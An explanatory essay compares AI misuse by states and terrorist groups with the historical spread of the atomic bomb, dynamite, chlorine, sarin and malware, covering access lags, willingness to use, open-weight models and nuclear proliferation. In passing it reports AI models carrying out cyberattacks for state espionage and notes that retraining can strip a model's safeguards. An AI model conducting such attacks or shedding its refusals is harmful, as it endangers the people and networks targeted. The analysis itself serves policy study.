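# Misuse of powerful AI by states and terrorists, compared with the spread of earlier weapons

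## What the comparison is about

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb design in 1949, but no terrorist group has ever used a nuclear weapon.

Writers on the risks of advanced AI often cite the history of nuclear weapons, a very dangerous invention that spread to only a few governments and that nobody has used in war since 1945. That history covers who got the bomb and how fast, and also who was prepared to use it once they had it, which need not go together. The comparison is about whether access and willingness to use work the same way for advanced AI in the hands of hostile states and armed groups.

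### Access and willingness

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others, who may develop it themselves, copy it, buy it, steal it or receive it as a gift. A holder is a state, group or person able to use a weapon or capability at will. A government that could build a bomb within a year is not yet a holder, and neither is a gang with a stolen warhead it cannot set off.

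The discovery-to-use interval is the time from the discovery or invention behind a weapon to its first hostile use. Its length depends on which event is taken as the start. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts twelve years from the first theory of nuclear weapons to Hiroshima, but counting from the discovery of fission gives fewer than seven. The access lag is the time between the first actor gaining a capability and another actor gaining it, which was about four years for the United States and the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. Willingness to use is the chance that a holder uses the weapon, given its aims, fear of retaliation and scruples.

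The atomic bomb in 1950 shows why willingness needs its own term. In the summer of 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and it attacked Hiroshima three weeks after its first test. By 1950 two countries had the bomb. The United States had far more bombs than in 1945, and from that summer its troops were fighting in Korea, but neither government used one. Use had stopped even though access had grown, and since the American ability to drop a bomb had certainly not shrunk, the explanation has to lie in willingness. 80,000 Hours gives international norms part of the credit for the fact that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. That may be right for the later decades, but in 1950 any such norm was at most five years old.

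Conversely, a group may be willing to kill on a large scale but unable to do it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a career to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to release one lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will supply the skill and so break the correlation. The best objection, in his view, is that people may not use their new ability. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and takes months of patient work, which would not suit most disturbed loners. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up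 over millions of people and several years.

This argument is plausible for individuals, though it relies more on a description of two kinds of people than on data about how many of each there are. It applies poorly to states. A government hires its experts, so leaders who want to do harm already have scientists who are able to do it. States therefore lack the safeguard that AI could weaken among individuals, which is that people with the motive tend not to have the ability.

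### Frontier models, hosted and open-weight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. "General" means that the same system can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions about chemistry. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* contrasts such models with systems limited to one function. Some authors reserve the term "frontier" for models whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety. A definition based only on capability ranking is better for studying diffusion, because it leaves open whether a given model is dangerous. Under this definition, a model can also fall behind the frontier without losing any of its abilities, because more capable models appear.

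Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users reach the model over the internet. The developer can then apply safeguards against harmful use, which include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring and banning accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can run and alter the model without the developer's consent. Nobody can ban the user of a downloaded copy, and further training can remove the refusals. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects a simple choice between open and closed models and credits open ones with benefits for research, but accepts that nobody can contain a model after its release.

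The difference bears on access lag. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. That is much shorter than the four years between the American and Soviet bombs, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The estimate comes from common benchmarks, which may overstate how well a model does real work. On the other hand, the Soviet lag was the time until one more government had the bomb, whereas the release of an open-weight model makes it available to anyone with suitable hardware, which has never been close to true of nuclear weapons.

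Publishing a model's weights may also make attackers more willing to misuse it. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace as well as harder to prevent. The threat of punishment depends on establishing who carried out an attack, so an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear. However, investigators have ways to identify an attacker other than tracing the use of a model.

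### Misuse, and the trouble with "hostile"

Misuse here means deliberate harm by people who use AI, not harm by AI systems that act against their own users or developers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates the two, listing cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and crime under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Much misuse has little to do with weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts misuse and crime among the risks already seen in actual incidents, but fraud committed with a chatbot has no useful counterpart in the history of nuclear weapons. The actors with useful counterparts in that history are states and non-state groups such as terrorists and insurgents, meaning organisations that use political violence without being recognised governments.

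"Hostile state" is harder to define, because its meaning depends on who is speaking. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those he fears would use AI to seize power or repress people, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, then AI companies, presumably including his own. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). President Trump was easing the ban on such sales at the time.

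Within weeks, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who describes the designation as a power reserved for use against firms controlled by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei.

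The only country so far to have used atomic bombs in war is the United States, a democracy fighting a country that had attacked it. The history of weapons therefore doesn't support the idea that only other people's governments use terrible weapons. In 1945, Japan would have put the United States at the top of a list of hostile states. It seems safest to call a state hostile only in relation to those it might attack, and to leave open which states are hostile.

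### Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons, and why others object

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), is the fullest survey of the comparison. It reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about AI. These works justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and violent uses, and matter to the rivalry of great powers. Often the argument rests simply on the size of the possible harm, for which nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent.

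The same works also describe large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software and hard to detect, private firms rather than governments lead its development, progress is very fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can still be useful, because researchers often use it in ways that do not require the two cases to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence. They draw warnings from history, for instance from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Researchers also cite such plans to argue that bold proposals deserve consideration today.

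This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas about policy, but it does not justify using it to make forecasts. The argument that terrorists will not get dangerous AI because they never got nuclear weapons works only if whatever kept those weapons from them also applies to AI. Hatz also repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the authors she reviews, that nuclear history is a single case, which is a good reason to look at other weapons as well. The 43 works she reviews cannot show how widely specialists accept the analogy, because she included only those that engage with the nuclear record and make recommendations for AI, and someone who thinks the comparison is a mistake would seldom write such a work.

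In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) grant one important similarity but see mostly differences. Both technologies depend on physical inputs that few actors control, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model needs advanced chips. But a reactor can produce power without the steps needed only for bombs, whereas no separate "mode" divides a model that helps to find drugs from one that helps to make a nerve agent. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are also fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, while a file is not. Companies, not governments, lead the field. By their figures, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

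They add that further training cheaply removes a model's guardrails, even when the company hasn't released the model openly. The point is much stronger for open weights, because anyone who wants to retrain a hosted model must either steal the weights or use the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, go further and doubt that chips are comparable to fissile material. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up in making chips, and better algorithms that do more with less hardware. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) is more favorable to the analogy but still locates the key difference in the speed of diffusion.

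Another of Horowitz and Kahn's objections makes it hard to define a holder of AI. A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees with performance. It is therefore more useful to ask who has a model that can do a particular thing, such as break into a well-defended network, than to ask who has AI. An access lag for AI is likewise meaningful only for a specific capability.

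Nearly all of these objections concern access. The critics say less about willingness, though the remedy that Klyman and Piliero propose depends on it. They argue that because states cannot stop one another from acquiring AI, they should agree to limit what they do with it, much as Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by cyberattack. Such an agreement would at most restrain governments that have something to lose, and terrorist groups would not be party to it.

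### Three roles for AI in an attack

Much of the quarrel comes from a disagreement about what AI is. Horowitz and Kahn write that it is not a weapon. Noahpinion replies, in effect, that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are or soon will be more powerful weapons than any gun. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a bomb, and that the law should ban particular destructive uses of it. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Derek Thompson that AI resembles a factory that makes cars and nuclear weapons at the same time. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because AI can play three different roles in an attack.

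An AI model can itself be the weapon. A clear example is a cyberattack in which the model finds a way in and carries out the damage or theft. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them on a large scale and for state-sponsored espionage. When AI is used this way, anyone who can run a capable enough model without effective safeguards very nearly has the weapon, so the weapon spreads as the model does.

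AI can help someone make or use a different weapon, such as a germ, a poison or a drone. Access to the model is then only part of what the attacker needs, along with materials, equipment, somewhere to work and usually some tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and by working beside others. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better the attacker does with AI than with existing means such as web search. Even if a model spread to everyone on earth, few more people might acquire biological weapons if the obstacle is laboratory work, but many more could if it is expert advice. An attacker could also use AI both as a weapon and to help make another one in the same operation. 80,000 Hours considers it unlikely that cyberattacks alone could threaten human survival, and worries more that one might give a malicious group the information it needs for a biological weapon.

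AI can also give a violent organisation general help, by translating its propaganda, sorting its intelligence, managing its money or advising its leaders. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a state on strategy. Most uses will be more mundane, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the most common military ones to be tasks like decision support. The telephone or the lorry is a better precedent for this role than the bomb, because there is no first use that could be dated and no obvious act to deter. An army or an insurgency may become much more effective without anyone being able to tell which of its attacks depended on AI.

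## From the discovery of fission to Hiroshima, and the pace of other weapons

Six years and seven months passed between the discovery of fission and the attack on Hiroshima. For more than half of that time, the American government spent very little on a bomb. Nearly all the spending and most of the labour came in the last three years, so politics and spending explain the length of the interval at least as much as physics does.

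### Fission and the attempt at secrecy

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found much lighter elements among the products. They sent their findings to Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled from the Nazis to Sweden. Meitner and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. The American Institute of Physics dates the first published results to January 1939 and Meitner and Frisch's explanation to February.

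A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material in which it would work. He patented the idea in 1934 and later handed the patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves open whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither.

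The discovery of fission made the idea much easier to come up with. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names three physicists who reached it independently within about a week: Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer. Szilard, by then in New York, tried to stop Fermi and Joliot-Curie from publishing. Fermi opposed secrecy, but at a meeting with Szilard and Edward Teller in March 1939 he agreed to go along with the majority. Joliot-Curie, in Paris, declined. His team published articles in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April, and the second showed that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project at the war office began immediately afterwards.

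MIRI's summary says Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes, and the German dates fit that claim. But if three physicists had the idea within a week, somebody else would probably have published it within months. Szilard needed every capable laboratory to keep quiet, so one refusal was enough to defeat him. *Scientists with a secret*, an article in *Physics Today*, says self-censorship among physicists became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt, when the main result had long been in print.

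The later secrecy may still have done some good. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had got their own measurement of graphite wrong, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably kept them dependent on it, though he notes that Soviet physicists published the correct result and the Germans apparently missed it. The censorship also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed in 1940 that prominent American names had vanished from the journals and guessed the reason.

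### From a memorandum to Hiroshima

Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had supposed. A French estimate published the year before had been in tons. Frisch and Peierls sent their findings to the British government instead of a journal, and warned that Germany might already be working on a bomb. They argued that since no shelter would protect against such a weapon, the best answer was to be able to threaten the same in return.

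The government set up a group code-named MAUD to look into it. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years, and that existing aircraft could carry it.

The American effort had begun earlier but achieved less. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt about German research. Roosevelt appointed a committee that October. The government first provided money, $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010). In a May 1941 review, scientists advised that a bomb was possible at some point but certainly not before 1945.

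The British findings changed the minds of the people in charge. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, took them to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and received permission to find out whether a bomb could work and what it would cost. Gosling writes that Bush acted on a draft of the MAUD report soon after it arrived in July. Ord gives more weight to Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, who kept the report from his own scientists until an Australian physicist, Mark Oliphant, flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

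The pessimistic American review was right about the date. The MAUD Committee's date was off by two years, and the American plants for enriching uranium cost more than forty times what the committee had estimated. But it was right that a bomb was feasible, and without that conclusion nobody would have paid for the plants. A more accurate estimate of the cost might have led a government to give up on the bomb.

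The National Park Service gives 18 June 1942 as the official start of the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb. In September, General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received top priority for supplies. According to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor*, Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports field. The government therefore committed to an industrial programme before anyone had shown that a chain reaction would work.

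The test explosion, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the attack on Hiroshima followed 21 days later, on 6 August. Trinity tested a plutonium design, but the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used uranium and had never been tested. The date of the Hiroshima attack depended on when the bomb would be ready and then on the weather over Japan. The United States dropped a bomb of the tested design on Nagasaki on 9 August, 24 days after Trinity.

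### Cost, staff and the reasons for the speed

Ord puts American spending on the bomb up to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion, including the refitting of bombers and the training of crews. The country spent about that much on the war every nine days. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the project's monthly accounts reach that total only in December 1946. About 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mostly for enriching uranium, and 20 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

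The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked in June 1944 at 125,310, not counting several thousand soldiers. More people than that took part over the whole project, because turnover was high. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers quit or lost their jobs every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb up to August 1945, or one American in 250. Wellerstein assumes steady turnover and counts anyone hired twice as two people, so the estimate is probably too high.

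The war explains much of the hurry, but its effects differed between countries. The American programme spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The United States had a reason to hurry, and it also had factories, workers and universities that were safe from bombing. Britain had better theory in 1941 but couldn't spare the industry. The Soviet Union put its research aside when Germany invaded, and Japan ran short of materials.

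Many of the scientists joined because they believed they were racing Germany. Frisch later said that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German was very probably working on it. Germans were working on it, but their programme lost its priority in 1942 and never got a reactor to run. Germany could have afforded a larger programme, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The Allies learned how far behind the Germans were only late in the war, partly because they had done little spying on them. Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing if he had known this.

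Fear of Germany got the Manhattan Project started, but nobody in authority treated Germany's surrender on 7 May 1945 as a reason to stop. The monthly accounts show more spending that May than in any other month of the year, though some of it must have gone on contracts from before the surrender.

The project also spent money to save time. Groves and his colleagues built plants for several methods of enriching uranium before they knew which worked best, and they made plutonium as well. The uranium and plutonium bombs were dropped three days apart, though Ord describes them as finished within three days of each other and calls this remarkable. By his count, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A government with ten years and no enemy could have tried the methods one at a time and saved much of the money. The bomb therefore took six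 and a half years for a rich country that was willing to pay for duplicates, and a country that was poorer or under less pressure would have needed longer.

### The decision to use the bomb

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, had known little about the country's secret war work, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed him on the bomb on 25 April. Planning for its use had already begun. A committee of scientists and air force officers under Groves looked for cities that American bombers had not yet hit, because an attack there would make the strongest impression. Stimson removed Kyoto from the list because of its cultural importance, and Nagasaki replaced it.

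Over lunch on 31 May, the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators advising on the bomb, discussed demonstrating it to the Japanese before using it in an attack, and rejected the idea. Members worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move American prisoners to the site or shoot down the aircraft, and that a demonstration would remove the shock of surprise. The committee recommended an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

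Some of the project's scientists objected. In June a group in Chicago under James Franck argued for first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, because they expected an attack without a prior demonstration to set off an arms race. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. According to Ord, the petition never reached Truman.

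The order to attack went out on 25 July. A day later the Allies called on Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction", without mentioning a new weapon or the future of the emperor. Japan rejected the demand on 29 July. Washington could still have cancelled the order, but the dates suggest that it expected the attack to go ahead. Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans.

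Historians disagree about why the United States used the bomb. The traditional account, which Stimson set out in 1947, is that it spared both sides an invasion of Japan. Gar Alperovitz argued in the 1960s that the main purpose was to intimidate the Soviet Union. Gosling lends this some support, recording that the success of Trinity stiffened Truman against Stalin's demands at the Potsdam conference. But this shows only that American leaders saw a diplomatic benefit in the bomb, not that they would have held it back without one. Barton Bernstein, among others, treats the effect on Moscow as a bonus.

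Scholars also disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs. American codebreakers were reading messages in which Japanese officials sought to end the war without surrendering unconditionally. Ord thinks the demand for unconditional surrender was unreasonable and began as a slip of the tongue, because Roosevelt later said the phrase had popped into his head in January 1943. That story is doubtful, since Roosevelt had raised the policy with his military chiefs earlier that month. Richard Frank, who has studied the same intercepted messages, finds no sign that Japan's leaders had agreed on terms the Allies could have accepted. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa holds that the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria did more than the bombs to end the war. The attack began on 9 August, the day Nagasaki was bombed, so the two effects are very hard to separate.

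In the summer of 1945 American leaders were already willing to use the bomb, and the date of first use depended on when it was ready. None of these accounts describes a government that had the bomb ready and spent months deciding whether to drop it. Mass killing of civilians was also not new, since one air raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed nearly 100,000 people with ordinary firebombs.

### How long other weapons took

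The table gives the time from discovery to first hostile use for fission and five other technologies. Each interval starts when somebody first had the substance, machine or effect itself, whether or not anyone had thought of using it as a weapon. It ends with the first well-documented hostile use, with separate columns for states and non-state groups. Lone criminals do not count as non-state groups.

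| Technology | Start | First use by a state | Interval | First use by a non-state group | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, December 1938 | United States, Hiroshima, August 1945 | 6 years 7 months | None | Still open |
| Chlorine | Carl Scheele makes the gas, 1774 | Germany, Ypres, April 1915 | 141 years | Tamil Tigers, Sri Lanka, 1990 | 216 years |
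| Sarin | German chemists make it, 1938 | Iraq, against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, by 1988 | At most 50 years | Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1994 | 56 years |
| Dynamite | Alfred Nobel's patent, 1867 | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | 3 to 4 years | People's Will, attack on the Russian tsar's train, 1879 | 12 years |
| Aeroplane as bomber | Wright brothers' flight, December 1903 | Italy, in Libya, November 1911 | Almost 8 years | Mexican rebels, against government gunboats, May 1913 | 9 years 5 months |
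| Military malware | Fred Cohen demonstrates a computer virus, 1983 | Stuxnet, against Iran's enrichment plant, by 2009 | About 26 years | No clear case of damage to machinery | Still open |

Several entries involve judgement. Iraq used sarin in 1988 and may have used it earlier in its war with Iran. The Mexican rebels of 1913 controlled the state of Sonora and its revenues, so they were rather well equipped for a non-state group. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is usually considered the first malware to break industrial equipment, but governments had already used malicious software for spying. Starting that row with espionage would make the interval shorter and its end date much less certain.

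The starting points also differ in how close they were to a weapon. Nobel's dynamite was a finished product that an army engineer could use immediately, while fission in 1938 was a laboratory effect. The bomb's six and a half years therefore include all the engineering, and dynamite's three or four include almost none, which makes the bomb's pace look more impressive and dynamite's less so.

Choosing a different starting date can completely change the interval in a row. For more than a century after its discovery in 1774, chlorine was an industrial chemical used for bleaching. Its interval is about four months if counted from the winter of 1914, when the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing it against enemy trenches. The atomic bomb's interval shrinks to just under three years if counted from Groves's appointment, and to three weeks if counted from Trinity. All of these dates are valid,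 but an interval counted from the discovery includes the time needed to see a military use, while one counted from the proposal or the first working device covers mostly the time needed to build, deploy and decide.

The wait for a suitable war explains much of the rest. Armies first used dynamite, chlorine and the aeroplane in wars that began for unrelated reasons. If Italy had not invaded Libya in 1911, somebody would have dropped the first bomb from an aeroplane in another war soon afterwards. The interval would then be longer, even though the aeroplane would have been no harder to turn into a weapon. However, states at war do not always use the weapons they have. Germany had sarin throughout the Second World War and did not use it.

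In the four rows with an end date in both columns, the state came first, by between about eighteen months and 75 years. Malware would reverse that order if criminals were counted, because in 1989, some twenty years before Stuxnet, someone mailed out floppy disks carrying a program that locked victims' files and displayed a demand for payment. Malware required no factory or army, and it resembles an AI model more than any other technology in the table does.

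The table has a more serious problem as evidence about new weapons in general, because it includes only technologies that somebody used. It leaves out the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952 and nobody has used in war. It also leaves out the radioactive poisons that some American atomic scientists began to study in 1943, for fear that Germany was preparing them, and then abandoned. A statistician would keep such cases in the sample and record the hydrogen bomb's interval as "more than 73 years so far". Without them, an average of the table's rows would overstate both how quickly new weapons are used and how likely they are to be used at all. Six cases would also be too few for a useful average.

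### A start date for AI

The best start date for frontier models as a class is probably June 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. As with the discovery of fission, the result was open and anyone could build on it. Physicists in several countries were thinking about bombs within months of Hahn and Strassmann's results, but hardly anyone saw a connection to weapons in the transformer paper, which was about machine translation.

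Other starting dates are easy to defend. The field took its name from a proposal for a workshop held at Dartmouth College in 1956. The current boom in neural networks, the kind of program behind all frontier models, dates from an image-recognition contest in 2012. The public first got easy access to a capable chatbot in November 2022, with ChatGPT. The interval to the beginning of 2026, by which time Amodei could report AI-led cyberattacks for state espionage, is about seventy years from Dartmouth, under nine from the transformer and just over three from ChatGPT. People can therefore choose a starting date to support either the claim that AI became a weapon at unprecedented speed or the claim that the alarm is overdone.

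More careful reading of the history won't settle this, because AI is not one invention. Its abilities also grow gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn objected to the nuclear comparison, so it has no single start date like that of the first chain reaction in Chicago. The end date is also hard to set. AI-led espionage is a hostile use, but it is not evidence of how soon anyone will use AI to help make a biological weapon.

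A forecast is better if it measures the time to misuse separately for each kind of harm, starting when a model first does the harmful task in a test. Cohen's 1983 demonstration was a comparable starting point for malware. By the time a model can do the task, most of the research is done, and the remaining delay is mainly the time it takes someone willing to misuse such a model to get one. The starting date is still open to dispute, because developers test their models in private and may not release the most dangerous ones. It is earlier for the developer, and for a government that steals the weights, than for a group that has to wait for an open-weight model of the same ability.

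## How the atomic bomb spread to other states

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American test in New Mexico. Eight more states have built nuclear weapons since then, most recently North Korea, which first tested one in October 2006. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, so nine states have nuclear weapons today.

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. At the end of the 1970s only eight did, even counting India, which had set off a single device. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing a danger he hoped to avoid, so it is a little unfair to treat his figure as a failed forecast. But the political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2016) observe in *Nuclear Politics* that the bomb has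 spread much more slowly than most specialists expected.

### Dates and lags

The table counts each state's access lag from the American test of July 1945.

| State | First bomb | Access lag |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months |
| Israel | About 1967, no acknowledged test | About 22 years |
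| India | May 1974 | 28 years 10 months |
| South Africa | Late 1979, no acknowledged test | About 34 years |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s, first test May 1998 | 42 to 44 years |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 years 3 months |

Three of these dates are debatable. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and historians usually date its first weapons to around the June 1967 war. Pakistan had a usable bomb about a decade before it tested one. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and did not follow it with a systematic weapons programme, so by a strict definition it became a nuclear-armed state only later.

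The lags grow from four years to sixty-one, but each includes the years in which a government was not trying to build a bomb, so the growth doesn't show that the bomb became harder to build. France began secret weapons research in December 1954 and tested a bomb just over five years later. Britain took less than six years from its decision of January 1947, and South Africa about five from its prime minister's approval in 1974. China needed nearly ten years and Pakistan at least fifteen. The time from decision to bomb therefore varied much less than the lag, and most of the difference between France's lag and North Korea's comes from when each government decided it wanted the weapon.

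### Espionage, allies and the Khan network

Every state in the table did most of the work itself, but nearly all had some help. The Soviet Union got its help through several spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, went to Los Alamos with the British team and passed documents on the bomb to Soviet intelligence until after the war. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American.

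In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The effect of the spying can't be estimated more precisely, partly because a shortage of uranium also held the programme back. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, later recalled an estimate that this had saved a year. On these figures, the captured uranium may have saved about half as much time as the spying.

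The Soviet Union had stolen plans for the bomb, but it still needed an industry to make one. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, points out that it had to build this industry from nothing and work out again the methods the Americans had already developed. This took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had. Britain had Fuchs himself until his arrest in 1950, as well as other veterans of Los Alamos, but it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. Britain had started later and had less to spend, and these disadvantages evidently mattered more than its better access to people who knew how the American bomb worked.

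Congress cut off American nuclear help to Britain with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Other states gave their allies more help, at least for a time. French companies built Israel's reactor at Dimona. The Soviet Union trained Chinese specialists and in 1957 promised China a sample bomb, but it broke the promise two years later and China finished the work alone. If the press reports that Dennis cites are right, in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs.

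Dennis thinks this gift hardly sped Pakistan up, since its engineers still had to learn how to build the Chinese device. This is hard to check, because nobody knows when Pakistan would have had a bomb without it. But if a state needed only plans and material, Pakistan should have had a bomb within months, and it seems to have taken several years. Debs and Monteiro note that many other states received a great deal of nuclear assistance and never built a bomb.

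Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took Urenco's designs and the names of its parts suppliers back to Pakistan, where he went on to run the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much of this the Pakistani government approved is still disputed.

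Libya was the most ambitious customer. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Libya gave up the project in December 2003, with much of the equipment still in its crates. Dennis doubts that the system would have worked, because Libya had few people able to run it and would have kept depending on its supplier for every skill. The doubt is reasonable, since Muammar Gaddafi had bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his forces could use. Of the three customers, only North Korea has built a bomb, and its first test used plutonium from its own reactor, not uranium enriched with Khan's equipment. Khan's clearest success as a supplier was getting Iran's enrichment programme started.

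### Fissile material and skill

All these programmes needed fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). Making it was the largest part of the work, as it had been for the Manhattan Project. According to Dennis, even after the spending on Oak Ridge, the United States had enough enriched uranium for only one bomb by August 1945 and did not expect enough for another until January 1946.

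The plants that make material for bombs are also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used reactor fuel either give off detectable traces or require large, observable facilities. But the final stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on the production of material, which other governments can try to obstruct once they are warned of it.

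Inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. Iraqi engineers had revived an enrichment method that the Americans had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s and then abandoned. According to Dennis, foreign analysts had assumed that Iraq would begin where more recent programmes had left off. This case involves only one country and one method, but it shows that a government can miss a large industrial programme while watching for a more modern one.

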